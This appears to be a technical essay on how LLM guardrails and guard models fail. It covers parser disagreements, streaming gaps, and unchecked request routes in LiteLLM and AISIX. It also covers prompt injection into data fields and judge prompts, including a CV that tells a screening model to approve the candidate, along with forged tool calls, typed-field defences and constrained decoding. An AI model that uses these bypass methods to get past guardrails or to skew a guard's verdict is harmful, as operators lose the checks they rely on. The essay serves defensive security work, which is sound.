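An application often transforms text after a guardrail has approved it. If T is the transformation, the application acts on P_app(T(y)), so comparing the two parsers on y alone misses any differences that T introduces.

JSON lets a writer replace any character in a string with a numeric code, which a parser turns back into the character. Bray warns that programs which compare strings without decoding them first may treat equal strings as different. Similarly, a guardrail that searched raw JSON for a banned word could miss it if the word appeared only after the application decoded the text.

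Decoding first helps only if both sides decode the same way. Ali and Smith describe a 2020 flaw in F5's network equipment, which used two servers to handle each request. Both servers converted web addresses to a standard form before using them, but their standard forms differed. The front server could therefore forward an address it treated as harmless, and the back server would use it to fetch a protected file.

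Streaming creates a related problem, because the guardrail may have to decide before the output is complete. In the printer example, a guardrail that checked `copies` as soon as it arrived would approve the first value, 2, before the model had written the second, 200. It would act like a parser that keeps the first value, regardless of how its JSON library handles duplicate keys in complete objects.

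AISIX holds streamed text back until an enforcing guardrail has checked it, either all at once or in sections. This lets the guardrail catch phrases that span several pieces of the stream. The default buffer is 262,144 bytes. If a response exceeds the buffer, AISIX blocks it unless the operator has chosen to release text that the guardrail couldn't fully inspect.

Holding the text back isn't enough if the guardrail can't read it. A stream arrives as a series of events, and AISIX treats unreadable events differently depending on the route:

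- On the chat completions route, it decodes each event and builds a new one to send on, so anything it can't decode is lost.
- On two other routes, it removes events that aren't valid JSON. But if an event is valid JSON of an unfamiliar type, AISIX forwards it without checking its text.
- On passthrough routes, which forward a provider's own format, it gives the guardrail the raw text of any event it can't parse.

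The second policy leaves a gap, which the documentation describes as deliberate because rejecting unfamiliar event types would cut off responses that work today. That is reasonable for a product whose providers keep adding event types, but the gap means that a "buffered and scanned" response may contain bytes that no guardrail read.

### Content that the guardrail never reads

The guardrail and the next component differ most when the guardrail processes none of the text and the next component processes all of it. CVE-2026-12797 is an example in LiteLLM, an open-source program that gives applications one interface to many model providers. The flaw is on the request side, so the unchecked text is a user's prompt, which the model then processes.

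LiteLLM has a function that checks prompts for banned keywords before they reach a model. OSV's *CVE-2026-12797* (2026) reports that in versions up to 1.82.5, requests through the Completions interface could bypass this check. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-12797*, administrators believe their blocklist and content-safety checks are active, but no input validation runs. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-51211 · Berriai · Litellm* (2026) advises updating to version 1.82.6 or later.

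The cause was probably a difference in message format. A request in the older completions format has a single prompt, while a chat request has a list of messages. A function that looked only for messages would find nothing to search in a completions request. P_guard(y) would then be empty, and the request would pass because empty text contains no banned words. A guardrail needs to treat finding no text as a parse failure, not as finding no violation.

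The severity scores for this flaw are low to moderate: OSV gives it 2.1 out of 10, Red Hat a preliminary 4.3 and Positive Technologies 6.5, each using a different version of the scoring system. Red Hat explains that the flaw doesn't let anyone run code or steal data. Its score makes sense as a rating of LiteLLM itself. But the harm from a missing content check depends on what the operator was relying on it to stop, which the scores can't reflect.

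A similar gap affected LiteLLM's support for the Responses API, a newer OpenAI format. The release notes for LiteLLM's *v1.90.4* describe a fix to the shared code that finds the text in a request. Guardrails from several companies, including Lakera's and Microsoft's Azure Content Safety, depended on this code, so the gap affected all of them and a single fix repaired them. After the fix, they check and redact Responses requests as they already did chat requests.

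Permission checks can have the same gap. Corgea's *Open WebUI's responses passthrough endpoint lacks access control authorization* describes a flaw, with a severity of 7.1, in Open WebUI, a self-hosted web interface for language models. The chat endpoint checked whether a user was allowed to use a particular model, but the responses endpoint checked only that the user was logged in, so any logged-in user could reach any model.

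Some content goes unchecked by design. AISIX no longer scans a model's reasoning. It used to do so on some routes as a side effect, so a banned term that appeared only in the reasoning would block the response. It also doesn't run guardrails on uploaded or downloaded files, and its usage records don't show that these files were skipped. NeMo Guardrails separates the model's reasoning from its answer and stores the reasoning in a variable, according to NVIDIA's *Guardrailing Bot Reasoning Content*, but the reasoning is checked only if the operator sets up a guardrail to read that variable.

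Leaving reasoning out is defensible if it reaches no user or program. But if the application displays the reasoning or passes it to another agent, it becomes part of P_app(y) and the guardrail should cover it.

Tool calls can go uninspected because of what the operator attached the guardrail to. In AISIX, a guardrail attached to a model never inspects calls made through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, because those calls aren't addressed to a model. To cover them, the operator has to attach the guardrail more broadly. If a request goes to a group of models, AISIX also skips any guardrail attached to the individual model that answers it.

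### Making the two readings agree

The most direct remedy is to parse the output once. A program converts y into an object v, the guardrail checks v, and the application receives v instead of y. Even if the parser has a bug, the guardrail and the application use the same value. In the printer example, both might receive 2 or both might receive 200, and the limit works in either case.

This is easiest when the guardrail and the application run in the same program. For commands, the agent can give the operating system a program name and a list of arguments instead of a line of text for the shell to parse, but it then loses the shell's features. A language model used as a guard takes text as input, so the program has to convert v back to text for it. Parsing once also doesn't stop a later component from treating a string inside v as something other than data, as happened in a serialisation flaw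 in LangChain, a library for building AI applications.

If the guardrail and the application are separate programs, the guardrail can write v out again in one fixed form and forward the new text in place of the original. Call this text C(v). The condition then becomes

P_app(C(v)) = v

This is much easier to satisfy, because the parsers only have to agree on the strings that C produces, not on every string a model might write. A guardrail that keeps the first value would forward `{"copies": 2}`, and every JSON parser should read that as 2. AISIX's chat completions route works roughly this way.

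Rewriting has drawbacks, though. When AISIX can't decode something on that route, the user doesn't get it. In one documented case, a provider answers a streaming request with an ordinary JSON document, and the user receives none of its content. AISIX also forwards thinking blocks from Anthropic's models unchanged, even when a rule requires masking something in them, because Anthropic signs the blocks and any change would invalidate the signature.

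The code that writes the new text can also be wrong. Möller and colleagues found parsers that turned valid JSON into invalid JSON when they wrote it back out. To convert all 22 parsers' outputs to a common form, they used a majority vote among three parsers, because relying on a single parser would have required one without errors. A guardrail's parser doesn't have to be error-free. If the guardrail misparses the model's output but checks and forwards the same misparsed version, the policy is still enforced, although the user may get the wrong result.

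A guardrail can also reject anything ambiguous instead of repairing it. In the printer table, a guardrail that rejects repeated keys is safe whichever value the application keeps, even if the two numbers are swapped. Möller and colleagues recommend stricter rules of this kind, such as I-JSON, a restricted version of JSON that forbids repeated keys. This works only if the guardrail is at least as strict as the application and blocks what it rejects.

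Strict parsing also blocks useful output, as Han and Kim's format check did. An operator could remove harmless formatting marks before parsing, as long as the guardrail forwards the cleaned text, not the original, to the application.

The safest place to enforce a rule about an action is the component that carries it out. If the print server refuses jobs of more than 10 copies, it applies the limit to the number it is about to use, so how the guardrail parsed the number doesn't matter. Similarly, a coding agent can run commands in an environment that can't change files, so no parser has to work out which commands are read-only. But this works only for rules that code can apply to an action, such as a limit, a file location or a user's permissions, so a print server couldn't enforce a rule against printing defamatory documents.

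The component also has to apply the rule every time. Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, let users list the tools it was allowed to run. The Hacker News' *Google Fixes CVSS 10 Gemini CLI CI RCE* (2026) reports that when users turned on automatic approval, the agent ignored this list and ran every tool call, including shell commands. Version 0.39.1 applies the list in that mode too. Google warned that some automated workflows had depended on the old behaviour and might now fail silently until their owners updated the list.

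Where two parsers have to remain, the operator can give both the same texts and compare what they extract, which is the method Möller and colleagues used on 22 libraries. As Ali and Smith caution, such testing can find disagreements but can't show that none are left. The operator also has to repeat it after an upgrade on either side, since a new version of a library can parse the same object differently, as Go's did.

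## Text in a data field that is read as an instruction or a verdict

Two programs can parse an object identically but treat a string inside it differently. Suppose a recruitment system stores each application as a JSON object that includes a cover letter. The schema requires the letter to be a string of at most 3,000 characters, and every parser extracts the same letter. A web page displays the letter as text, but a language model that scores the application receives it as part of its prompt, so a sentence in the letter addressed to the model may change the score.

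The object is well formed in both cases. A schema determines which field holds a string, but the component that uses the string determines what it means. Field injection is content in a data field that a later component treats as an instruction, a verdict or a trusted object. It can happen in at least three ways:

- A guard or judge model receives the text it is judging in the same prompt as its own instructions.
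- A program rebuilds objects from saved data and mistakes some of the data for one of its own trusted objects.
- An agent platform acts on a tool call without checking that the model produced it.

### Judged text in the judge's prompt

NVIDIA's self-check puts the guard model's instructions and the chatbot's reply in one prompt. If the reply contains a sentence that resembles an instruction or a finished verdict, the guard may follow the instruction or copy the verdict. In that case, the parser correctly reads a verdict that the reply has influenced.

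Databases have a similar problem called SQL injection, in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. Programmers prevent it with parameterised queries, which keep the user's text separate so the database never interprets it as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why language models have no equivalent defence. A model only predicts the next token from all the text so far, and nothing inside it enforces a boundary between instructions and data. One of the post's examples is a CV containing a hidden instruction for a screening model to approve the candidate. Developers can make such attacks less likely to work, but David C thinks they may never eliminate them.

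n8n, a tool for automating workflows, has a component called the Guardrail node. OSV's *GHSA-fvfv-ppw4-7h2w* (2026) reports that a user of a workflow containing this node could write an input that bypassed the default guardrail instructions. The advisory doesn't explain the cause. Version 2.10.0 fixes the flaw, and operators who can't upgrade immediately can limit access to trusted users, which reduces the risk without removing it. The advisory gives severity scores of 3.7 and 6.3 out of 10, under two versions of the scoring system.

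### Data that becomes a trusted object

Programs often save an object as text (serialising) and rebuild it later (deserialising). JSON has no type for dates, for example, so a library might save one as `{"$type": "date", "value": "2026-03-01"}` and rebuild a date wherever it finds the key `$type`. If a user's own data contains that key, the library has to escape it, or mark it as ordinary data, when saving it. Otherwise, the library would later turn the user's data into a date.

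LangChain marked its own objects with a reserved key. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025), two of LangChain's saving functions, `dumps()` and `dumpd()`, didn't escape ordinary data that contained the key, so LangChain treated that data as a legitimate LangChain object when it loaded the data again.

The data could come from a model. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026), a longer advisory on the flaw, identifies the metadata fields attached to a model's response as the most common route. Someone could influence these fields through prompt injection, which means putting instructions in text that the model reads. Some of LangChain's streaming functions then saved and reloaded the fields internally, so an application could be vulnerable just from reloading data it had saved itself, without ever opening a stranger's file. A guard model that checked only the text of the reply would have missed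 the metadata.

The flaw could expose secrets such as passwords for other services, because LangChain's loading functions could fetch them from the program's environment variables by default. An attacker could also create objects with settings of their choice, and some of these objects make network calls or operate on files when created. An existing check limited the attacker to objects from LangChain's approved packages. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-68664* describes a more serious potential result, arbitrary code execution. This may refer to Jinja2 templates, which can run arbitrary code and which LangChain has blocked by default since the fix.

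OSV and Red Hat score the flaw 9.3 out of 10. The US National Vulnerability Database scores it 8.2, because it rates the harm as confined to the vulnerable component.

LangChain fixed the escaping in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5. It also changed the loading defaults so that a program rebuilds only objects from LangChain's core package and doesn't fetch secrets from the environment. These defaults limit the damage if data gets past the escaping again. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44843* (2026) describes a second way to bypass the escaping, along with older code that still accepted any LangChain object. LangChain fixed this flaw, which has a severity of 8.2, in versions 0.3.85 and 1.3.3.

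GitLab notes that applications are unlikely to be exposed to the second flaw if they first reduce incoming data to a fixed schema, such as a plain string. This works because the danger comes from nested keys, which a plain string does not have, so a schema that allowed arbitrary metadata would not have helped.

Other products have had similar escaping errors. Docker's *CVE-2025-68665* records the same mistake in LangChain's JavaScript version, and AWS's *CVE-2026-11393* (2026) describes a tool that could copy text from an agent's settings into a Python file as working code.

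### Tool calls without proof of origin

An agent's conversation is a list of messages, and each message can contain parts of different types, such as text, a tool call or a user's approval. A program that runs every tool call in the list relies on a part's type as evidence that the model wrote that part. But the type is only a label, and anyone who can add messages may be able to set it.

AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) describes a flaw of this kind in an Amazon agent platform. A logged-in user could run an agent's configured tools without involving the model or the security controls around it. AWS now rejects tool calls that the caller supplies in the final message of a request. A better guard model would not have fixed the flaw, because the tool calls did not come from the model's output.

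The remedy is to check where each part of a message came from. OSV's *CVE-2026-18236* lists three checks missing from Google's Agent Development Kit, which could accept a forged approval for a tool call. The kit didn't verify that the tool belonged to the agent, that the tool required approval, or that the approved arguments matched the original call in the conversation's history.

Matching against the history helps only if the history is trustworthy, and in Google's case the attacker could alter it. A platform could store the model's calls somewhere callers can't write to, or sign them, as Anthropic does with its models' thinking blocks. But a valid signature would show only that the model produced the call, which would still be true if injected text had misled the model.

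### Plain text compared with JSON and YAML

A labelled field may help a model recognise text as data, even though nothing enforces the boundary between data and instructions. *ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests this on AI agents. Its benchmark has 87 tasks in 28 simulated systems, including hospital billing and railway booking, with 512 tools in total. Tasks take about 16 steps on average. An attacking program adds an instruction, worded in one of six styles, to a text field that the agent will read during the task.

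Code then uses the final state of the simulated system to check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the injected one, so the scores don't depend on a judge model or a verdict parser. A language model wrote the checking code, but the code's results agreed with human judgement in more than 95% of sampled cases.

Attacks succeeded between 1.2% and 59.1% of the time on GPT-5, and between 1.2% and 75.0% on DeepSeek-V3.2, depending on which of the six styles of wording they used.

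The researchers tested tool results in free-form text and in two formats with named fields, JSON and YAML, keeping the other settings identical. Attacks succeeded substantially more often with free-form text than with either structured format.

Mou and colleagues hypothesize that models are more likely to treat an injected sentence as an instruction in free-form text because it has no clear boundaries, while the syntax of JSON and YAML partly isolates the sentence. Another of their results shows that any isolation is incomplete. Injections worked better in the last writable field of a tool result than in earlier ones, and position wouldn't matter if models treated every field purely as data.

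Some formats may also be harder for models to use. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) tested 13 models in 5,200 runs on web pages in several forms. The injected instructions worked in 3.9% of runs with plain text, 1.1% with HTML and 0.2% with raw responses. But with HTML and raw input, the models often failed before producing anything usable, so the lower rates aren't good evidence of resistance.

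This could explain part of ToolHazard's result, although JSON is much easier for a model to handle than a raw web page. Comparing how often agents completed the user's own task in each format would help separate the explanations. If JSON made attacks rarer without changing that completion rate, the case for isolation would be much stronger. Until then, structured output seems an easy way to reduce the risk but unwise to rely on as a boundary.

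### Escaping and message roles

Escaping is reliable when an ordinary program reads the text and the escaping covers every case, but it is much weaker when a language model reads the text. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, found that six models treated escaped, untrusted text in JSON as trusted data in 31.3% to 43.3% of tests. Adding unpredictable suffixes to the field names cut this to 3% or less.

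Developers can also put instructions and data in separate messages with different roles, such as "system", "user" and "tool". For example, a guard's policy could go in the system message and the text it judges in another. This should help because models are trained to give some roles priority, but no software enforces that priority.

Evidence on injection detectors, which are classifiers that look for instructions hidden in data, suggests that labeling the source of a text has mixed effects. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) examined Sheltron, a detector that accepts such labels. In one benchmark, Sheltron raised false alarms on 85.6% of clean tool results when they were labeled "other" and on 4.4% when they were labeled correctly.

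However, the correct label didn't consistently help Sheltron catch more injections. At a strict threshold that allowed few false alarms, it raised the share caught from 92.3% to 95.2% on one test set but lowered it from 30.3% to 20.1% on another. Similarly, removing markup from harmless software documentation cut false alarms from 24.6% to 5.6% for a detector called PIGuard, but neither this nor other format changes made PIGuard good at detecting injections at a strict threshold. A developer who saw only the drop in false alarms could easily overestimate the improvement.

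### Numbers and fixed choices in place of strings

A stronger defence limits what an agent receives from untrusted text. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) proposes having a model extract only the data the agent needs, in a strict format and subject to logical checks. An injected sentence won't fit in a field for a date or a price. But if the agent needs a sentence, such as the text of a complaint, the format has to allow sentences, and those can include injected instructions.

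*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action. In one example, an agent searches a user's files for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounting department. If a single model reads everything, instructions in a malicious file could make it send other documents to an attacker.

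In the safer design, a separate model reads each file and returns only true or false for whether it is an invoice. An attacker can still get a malicious file marked as an invoice, but could do the same by supplying a real one. This protection holds only if the model that writes the email attaches the files without reading them.

For *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) built and tested three agents along these lines. In each agent, a quarantined model reads the untrusted text, and a privileged model that can't read that text chooses the agent's actions. The quarantined model can pass the privileged model only integers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a list the developer wrote in advance. The model provider's software enforces these types during generation, using methods covered in the next section.

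In the shopping agent, the quarantined model reduces each product review to two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly the review supports the product and how relevant it is. In the calendar agent, the quarantined model turns an email thread into a list of one-hour slots. In the bug-fixing agent, the quarantined model turns a bug report into a category, an estimate of the fix's size, and a list of places in the code. It identifies files by their position in a sorted list, so it never has to pass on a file name as free text.

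| Agent | Test set | User's task completed: ordinary agent | User's task completed: typed fields | Attacks that succeeded: ordinary agent | Attacks that succeeded: typed fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 500 requests | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | 100 email threads | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 180 bugs | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The shopping and calendar agents performed about as well as before. The bug-fixing agent succeeded about a third less often, which Jacob and colleagues attribute to bug reports containing explanations that numbers and categories can't convey. Typed fields therefore reduce performance more when more of the useful information is in the wording.

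The zeros are less informative than they look because each agent faced one fixed attack, which tried to make it carry out a new command, and the design prevents agents from doing so. Nobody tried to make the quarantined model pass on false values. Jacob and colleagues exclude misleading content from their definition of prompt injection but acknowledge that it could still cause harm.

### How a fixed choice can still be wrong

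A field with k permitted values can carry at most log₂ k bits of information. A true-or-false field carries one bit, and two scores from 0 to 10 together carry about 6.9 bits, less than one ordinary character of text. This is far too little for a new instruction. A long list of numbers could encode a sentence, so Jacob and colleagues also limit the length of lists.

But a permitted value can still be wrong. A malicious review can't make the shopping agent leave the page, but it might cause the quarantined model to give a bad product a 10. The shopping agent limits this effect by using the median score. If one of eleven reviews is malicious, the median still falls between the fifth and sixth of the ten honest scores. If six are malicious, the attacker can set the median to any permitted score.

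A single guard model's verdict has no such protection. The verdict is already a choice between two values, and one of them is what an attacker wants. In the invoice example, a wrong answer sends one extra file to the accounting department. But if injected text makes the guard answer "safe" about an unsafe message, the guardrail has failed, even though the verdict has a valid type and the parser read it correctly. A fixed-choice field stops the guard from passing new instructions to later components, but it doesn't ensure that the guard chooses the right value.

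Free text can also reach a model after it has been stored. The calendar agent needs a description for each meeting, so the privileged agent copies one into the calendar without reading it. This is safe at the time, but an agent that later reads the calendar entry will have that untrusted text in its prompt. The developer has to keep track of such strings for as long as any model might read them.

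### Rules that overrule the verdict

Ordinary code can check a message without following any instructions in it. Temporal's *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides* describes a moderation system in which Claude classifies a message as "safe", "review" or "block" and returns the result in a fixed structure. A program then searches the original message for banned keywords, phone numbers and email addresses, and changes the verdict to "block" if it finds any.

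In Temporal's example, Claude classifies an advertisement as safe, but the program blocks it because it contains an email address. The record includes both the rule and Claude's reasoning, so a person can see why the two results differ. The reasoning is free text and may repeat parts of the advertisement, so it would need the same care as the advertisement if another model reviewed the records.

The rules can only make a verdict stricter, so an injection that makes the model miss a harmful message can't cancel a block. Suppose the model misses 10% of harmful messages, the rules miss 60%, and their errors are independent. Together they miss 6%. If an injection makes the model answer "safe" every time, the rules still catch 40%. But the model can't overturn the rules' false alarms either. The system would block a customer's request for help because it included an email address, even if the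 model classified it as safe.

Such rules work best for things with a recognisable form. David C advises against relying on lists of forbidden phrases to catch injected instructions, because people can reword an instruction in endless ways, and instead recommends fixed limits on what the system can do, such as reducing a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. An agent reading a stranger's email could then use only the tools that the stranger could use, even if a guard had wrongly labelled the email safe.

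## How schema-constrained decoding works and what it guarantees

Jacob and colleagues used typed fields against injected instructions, relying on software that kept the quarantined model from writing anything outside the permitted types. This method, constrained decoding, is the strictest of three ways to get a model's output into a fixed format. A developer can ask for the format in the prompt, check the finished output against a schema and reject what doesn't fit, or enforce the schema while the model is writing.

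A fourth option is to train the model to produce the required format. *Think Inside the JSON* (Agarwal, Joshi and Rojkova, 2025) lists training alongside prompting and constrained decoding. Llama Guard learned its two-line format through training. Like prompting, training makes the right format more likely but doesn't rule out any other output.

### Asking and checking

*Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) measured how well the first two methods work together on nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each model answered questions in three steps, with a schema in the prompt for each step. A program validated the output and, if validation failed, sent the error message back to the model, which could try again up to three times.

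Of 3,997 attempts, 1,126 (28.2%) failed. The failure rate ranged from 3.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 66.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which produced 878 of the failures. The overall rate therefore mostly reflects Claude Haiku 4.5's failures, and the unweighted average of the nine rates is 16.7%.

The most common fault, with 681 cases, was the model wrapping its JSON in code-formatting marks, which also caused failures in Han and Kim's format check. Removing the marks fixed only 48.0% of these outputs. Nearly all the others also contained text that was too long for its field, but the error message covered only the parsing failure. All 475 of Haiku 4.5's first attempts had the marks. On the second attempt, 240 passed and 165 still had them. From the third attempt on, every failure was over a length limit, and in 24 runs the model used up its attempts without meeting the limit. GPT-4o tended instead to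 return the schema itself without filling it in.

With retries, 948 of the 973 runs finished all three steps. Verma's schemas also had length limits and patterns for identifiers, so a guard that only has to write "safe" or "unsafe" should fail less often. But a guardrail has to finish before the user sees a reply, which leaves less time for retries.

### From schema to mask

Suppose the schema describes an object with one required field, `verdict`, whose value must be "safe" or "unsafe". Enforcement then works as follows:

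1. Before generation, software compiles the schema into an automaton, which is a set of states with rules for moving between them as text arrives. Nested formats also need a stack, so that the automaton can keep track of which brackets are still open.
2. At each step, the automaton's state determines which tokens the model may write next. A token is allowed if the text so far, plus that token, could still grow into a complete valid output. After `{"verdict": "`, the word `safe` is allowed and the word `harmful` is not.
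3. The software masks every other token by setting its probability to zero.
4. It rescales the probabilities of the allowed tokens so that they add up to one, picks a token, and moves the automaton to its new state.

The loop continues until the object is complete. The model can't write its end marker before then, because that token is masked too.

A model's tokens don't line up with the symbols of a grammar, which complicates constrained decoding. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a grammar with operators named `bvand`, `bvlshr` and `bvor`, where the model has so far written only `bv`. The parser can't process an operator until it is complete, so a separate component, the lexer, has to keep track of the partial word and work out which letters can follow.

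The check also has to cover the whole vocabulary at every step, which means 128,000 tokens for Llama 3 and 262,000 for Gemma 3 (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026, *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*). Running a parser on each token would slow generation considerably, so the tools do much of the work in advance. Li and colleagues' method computes masks for JSON schemas up to 30 times faster than the alternatives they tested.

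Some shortcuts weaken the guarantee. Li and colleagues report that one tool, Syncode, checks only the first two grammar symbols in each token, which reduces parsing but lets some invalid tokens through. Whether the output is guaranteed to be valid therefore depends on the software as well as the method.

### Feasible mass

Let p(t) be the probability the model gives to token t, and let A be the set of allowed tokens. After masking, the probability of t is

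q(t) = p(t) / Z if t is in A, and 0 otherwise,

where Z is the sum of p(t) over all tokens in A. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, call Z the feasible mass. It is the share of the model's probability that was on permitted tokens before the software removed the others.

Here is an invented case in which a guard reaches the verdict field and would most likely have written "I cannot assess this".

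| Next token | Before masking | Allowed? | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | 0.12 | Yes | 0.12 / 0.30 = 0.40 |
| unsafe | 0.18 | Yes | 0.18 / 0.30 = 0.60 |
| I (the start of "I cannot assess this") | 0.70 | No | 0 |

The feasible mass is 0.30. The guard will produce a valid object even though 70% of the probability was on an answer that the schema doesn't permit. If the software always picks the most likely token, the verdict will be "unsafe" every time. If it samples, the verdict will be "safe" on 40% of runs.

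A guard that had put 0.40 on "safe" and 0.60 on "unsafe" before the constraint was applied would produce the same objects equally often. A program that receives only the object therefore can't distinguish a guard that split its probability between the two verdicts from one that put most of its probability on giving no verdict.

Masking preserves the ratio between the allowed tokens, which is 2 to 3 in the example. Reddy and colleagues show that q is the closest distribution to p that puts all its probability on allowed tokens, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The distance at one step is log(1/Z), which is about 1.2 in the example and 0 when Z is 1. Reddy and colleagues call the sum of these distances over a whole output the "projection tax". *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation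 under Constrained Decoding* (2026) derives the same result but treats it only as a diagnostic when the software always picks the likeliest token. In that case, if the likeliest token was already allowed, masking doesn't change the choice, even when Z is low.

At the verdict position, Z is nearly the same as the label mass that Zhang and colleagues used to detect readings taken at the wrong position. A guardrail with enforced output could use Z for the same check if its software exposes the probabilities before masking.

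However, measuring Z only at the verdict would probably miss many refusals. A refusal usually begins with the model's first word, and once the software has forced the model to write `{"verdict": "`, few continuations other than a verdict make sense. Z could therefore be close to 1 at the verdict even if it was tiny at the opening brace. But a low Z at the brace doesn't necessarily mean the model would have refused. In one of Reddy and colleagues' examples, most of the first token's probability is on openings such as "Ok", which could just as well begin a short introduction to a normal answer.

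### One step at a time

The mask checks whether a token can lead to a valid output, but not how likely the model is to complete a valid output after choosing that token. This can distort the probabilities of whole outputs, even when the token probabilities at each step are as close as possible to the model's original ones.

Özgü and colleagues illustrate this with strings of five binary digits. The model assigns equal probability to all 32 strings, and the grammar allows 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1. If the model generated strings freely and a program discarded the invalid ones, each of the 17 valid strings would appear 1/17 of the time. With masking, the first digit is 0 half the time, and the grammar then forces every later digit to be 0. So 00000 appears half the time and each of the other 16 strings appears 1/32 of the time.

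SHIM is a small model designed to reduce the distortion that masking introduces. It estimates how likely each allowed token is to lead to a valid ending and adjusts the probabilities accordingly. Compared with masking, it reduced the KL divergence from the distribution produced by discarding invalid outputs and retrying by a factor of four to five on average, and generation took at most 1.25 times as long.

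For a guard, though, that distribution isn't always the better target. Suppose a guard gives "safe" and "unsafe" a probability of 0.5 each, and must follow "unsafe" with a category from the operator's list. If the list doesn't cover the detected harm well, the guard might put only 20% of its probability after "unsafe" on listed categories. Discarding invalid outputs would keep all of the "safe" answers and a fifth of the "unsafe" ones, so 83% of the remaining verdicts would be "safe". Plain masking keeps the verdict at 50–50 and distorts only the category, which is much less harmful.

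### Validity and speed

Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, such as extracting data from a receipt or calling a function. Each model ran without schema enforcement and with each of two open-source tools that enforce a schema, Outlines and XGrammar. Without enforcement, Qwen3-4B produced valid output on every task, and the other four models did so on 78.6% to 92.9% of tasks. With either tool, all five models produced valid output on every task.

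Only 8 of the 70 unenforced outputs were invalid, so the percentages make the problem look larger than it was in this test. But the method is designed to produce this result, and a larger sample would mainly test the tools for bugs.

The added time depends on the tool. XGrammar compiled a schema in 4 to 8 milliseconds and slowed generation by 1.6% to 3.7% on four of the five models. The fifth ran slightly faster, which Chavan attributes to chance. Outlines took 2.0 to 4.9 seconds per schema on average, depending on the model, and 19.5 seconds in the worst case. It also slowed generation by 9% to 13% on four of the five models.

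Compilation time matters less for a guardrail than for many applications, because a guardrail uses the same schema for every message. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs* documentation, the service keeps a compiled grammar for 24 hours after its last use, so only the first request, or one after 24 hours without requests, would have to wait for compilation.

Enforcement can even save time. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) found that the Guidance tool cut the time per token from 15.4 to 6.4 milliseconds on function-call schemas. Guidance inserts some of the output without generating it token by token. This should work well for a short verdict object, since the schema fixes most of its text in advance.

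### Valid but wrong

In Chavan's tests, enforcing the schema corrected some of the content as well as the format. Two models wrote prices as text, such as "4.98" in quotation marks, where the schema required numbers. When the tools forced these models to write numbers, the values were right and the models' scores on that task rose from 0 to 1.

Constrained decoding couldn't add an action that a model had left out. One task required two function calls, one to search the web and one to send an email. The smallest model made only the search call, with or without schema enforcement, and the schema accepted this because it required at least one call. Llama 3.2 1B made both calls under XGrammar and got a perfect score, but the body of its email was an empty numbered list, "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." The schema accepted the email because it required only that the body contain text.

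Researchers disagree about whether enforcing a schema also makes a model's reasoning worse. Reddy and colleagues describe a model asked to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and return only an object with an answer field. With the schema enforced, it returned 27, which is the value of 2x − 1. When they let it write an unrestricted draft first and enforced the schema on a second pass, it returned the correct answer, 14. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, this method raised a one-billion-parameter model's score from 15.2% to 39.0%.

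Geng and colleagues found that enforcing the schema improved accuracy slightly. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model scored 80.1% on GSM8K without enforcement and 81.6% to 83.8% with it, depending on the tool. Their schema put a reasoning field before the answer field, so the model could work through the problem inside the object. The schema in Reddy and colleagues' equation example left no space for reasoning.

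This difference probably accounts for much of the disagreement. It also complicates Reddy and colleagues' explanation that the draft helps by raising the feasible mass. A draft also gives the model room to reason, and either effect could produce the improvement. For a guard, both results support putting a short explanation before the verdict, as did Wahi's experiment with field order. Zhou's self-critique loop showed that output in a valid format can still contain a poor diagnosis.

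### Schemas that the software doesn't fully support

JSON Schema, the usual language for these descriptions, has dozens of features, and none of the six frameworks Geng and colleagues compared enforced them all. The researchers collected 9,558 real schemas and measured how many each framework accepted and how many it then produced valid output for. The table gives the results for simple function calls and for GitHub schemas with 100 to 500 fields.

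| Framework | Function calls: accepted | Function calls: valid output | Large schemas: accepted | Large schemas: valid output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 100% | 90% | 100% | 13% |
| Guidance | 98% | 96% | 60% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 98% | 95% | 61% | 39% |
| Outlines | 99% | 95% | 47% | 3% |
| XGrammar | 100% | 93% | 69% | 28% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 89% | 9% | 9% |
| Gemini | 86% | 86% | Under 1% | Not reported |

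These figures are from early 2025, and the tools have changed since. The companies' services ran on their own models while the open-source tools ran on a small Llama model, so the valid-output columns aren't a fair ranking. Some failures were timeouts, including most of Outlines' failures.

Frameworks handle unsupported schema features in different ways. OpenAI accepted few of the large schemas but produced valid output for every one it accepted. XGrammar accepted far more but often produced invalid output. On the official JSON Schema test suite, XGrammar failed to compile at least one schema in only 3 of the 45 categories but allowed invalid output in 38. Guidance had compilation errors in 25 categories and allowed invalid output in one.

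A guardrail is safer if the decoding tool rejects schema rules it can't enforce, because the operator finds out during setup. If the tool accepts a rule but doesn't enforce it, the operator gets no warning, so the program still has to validate the output afterwards.

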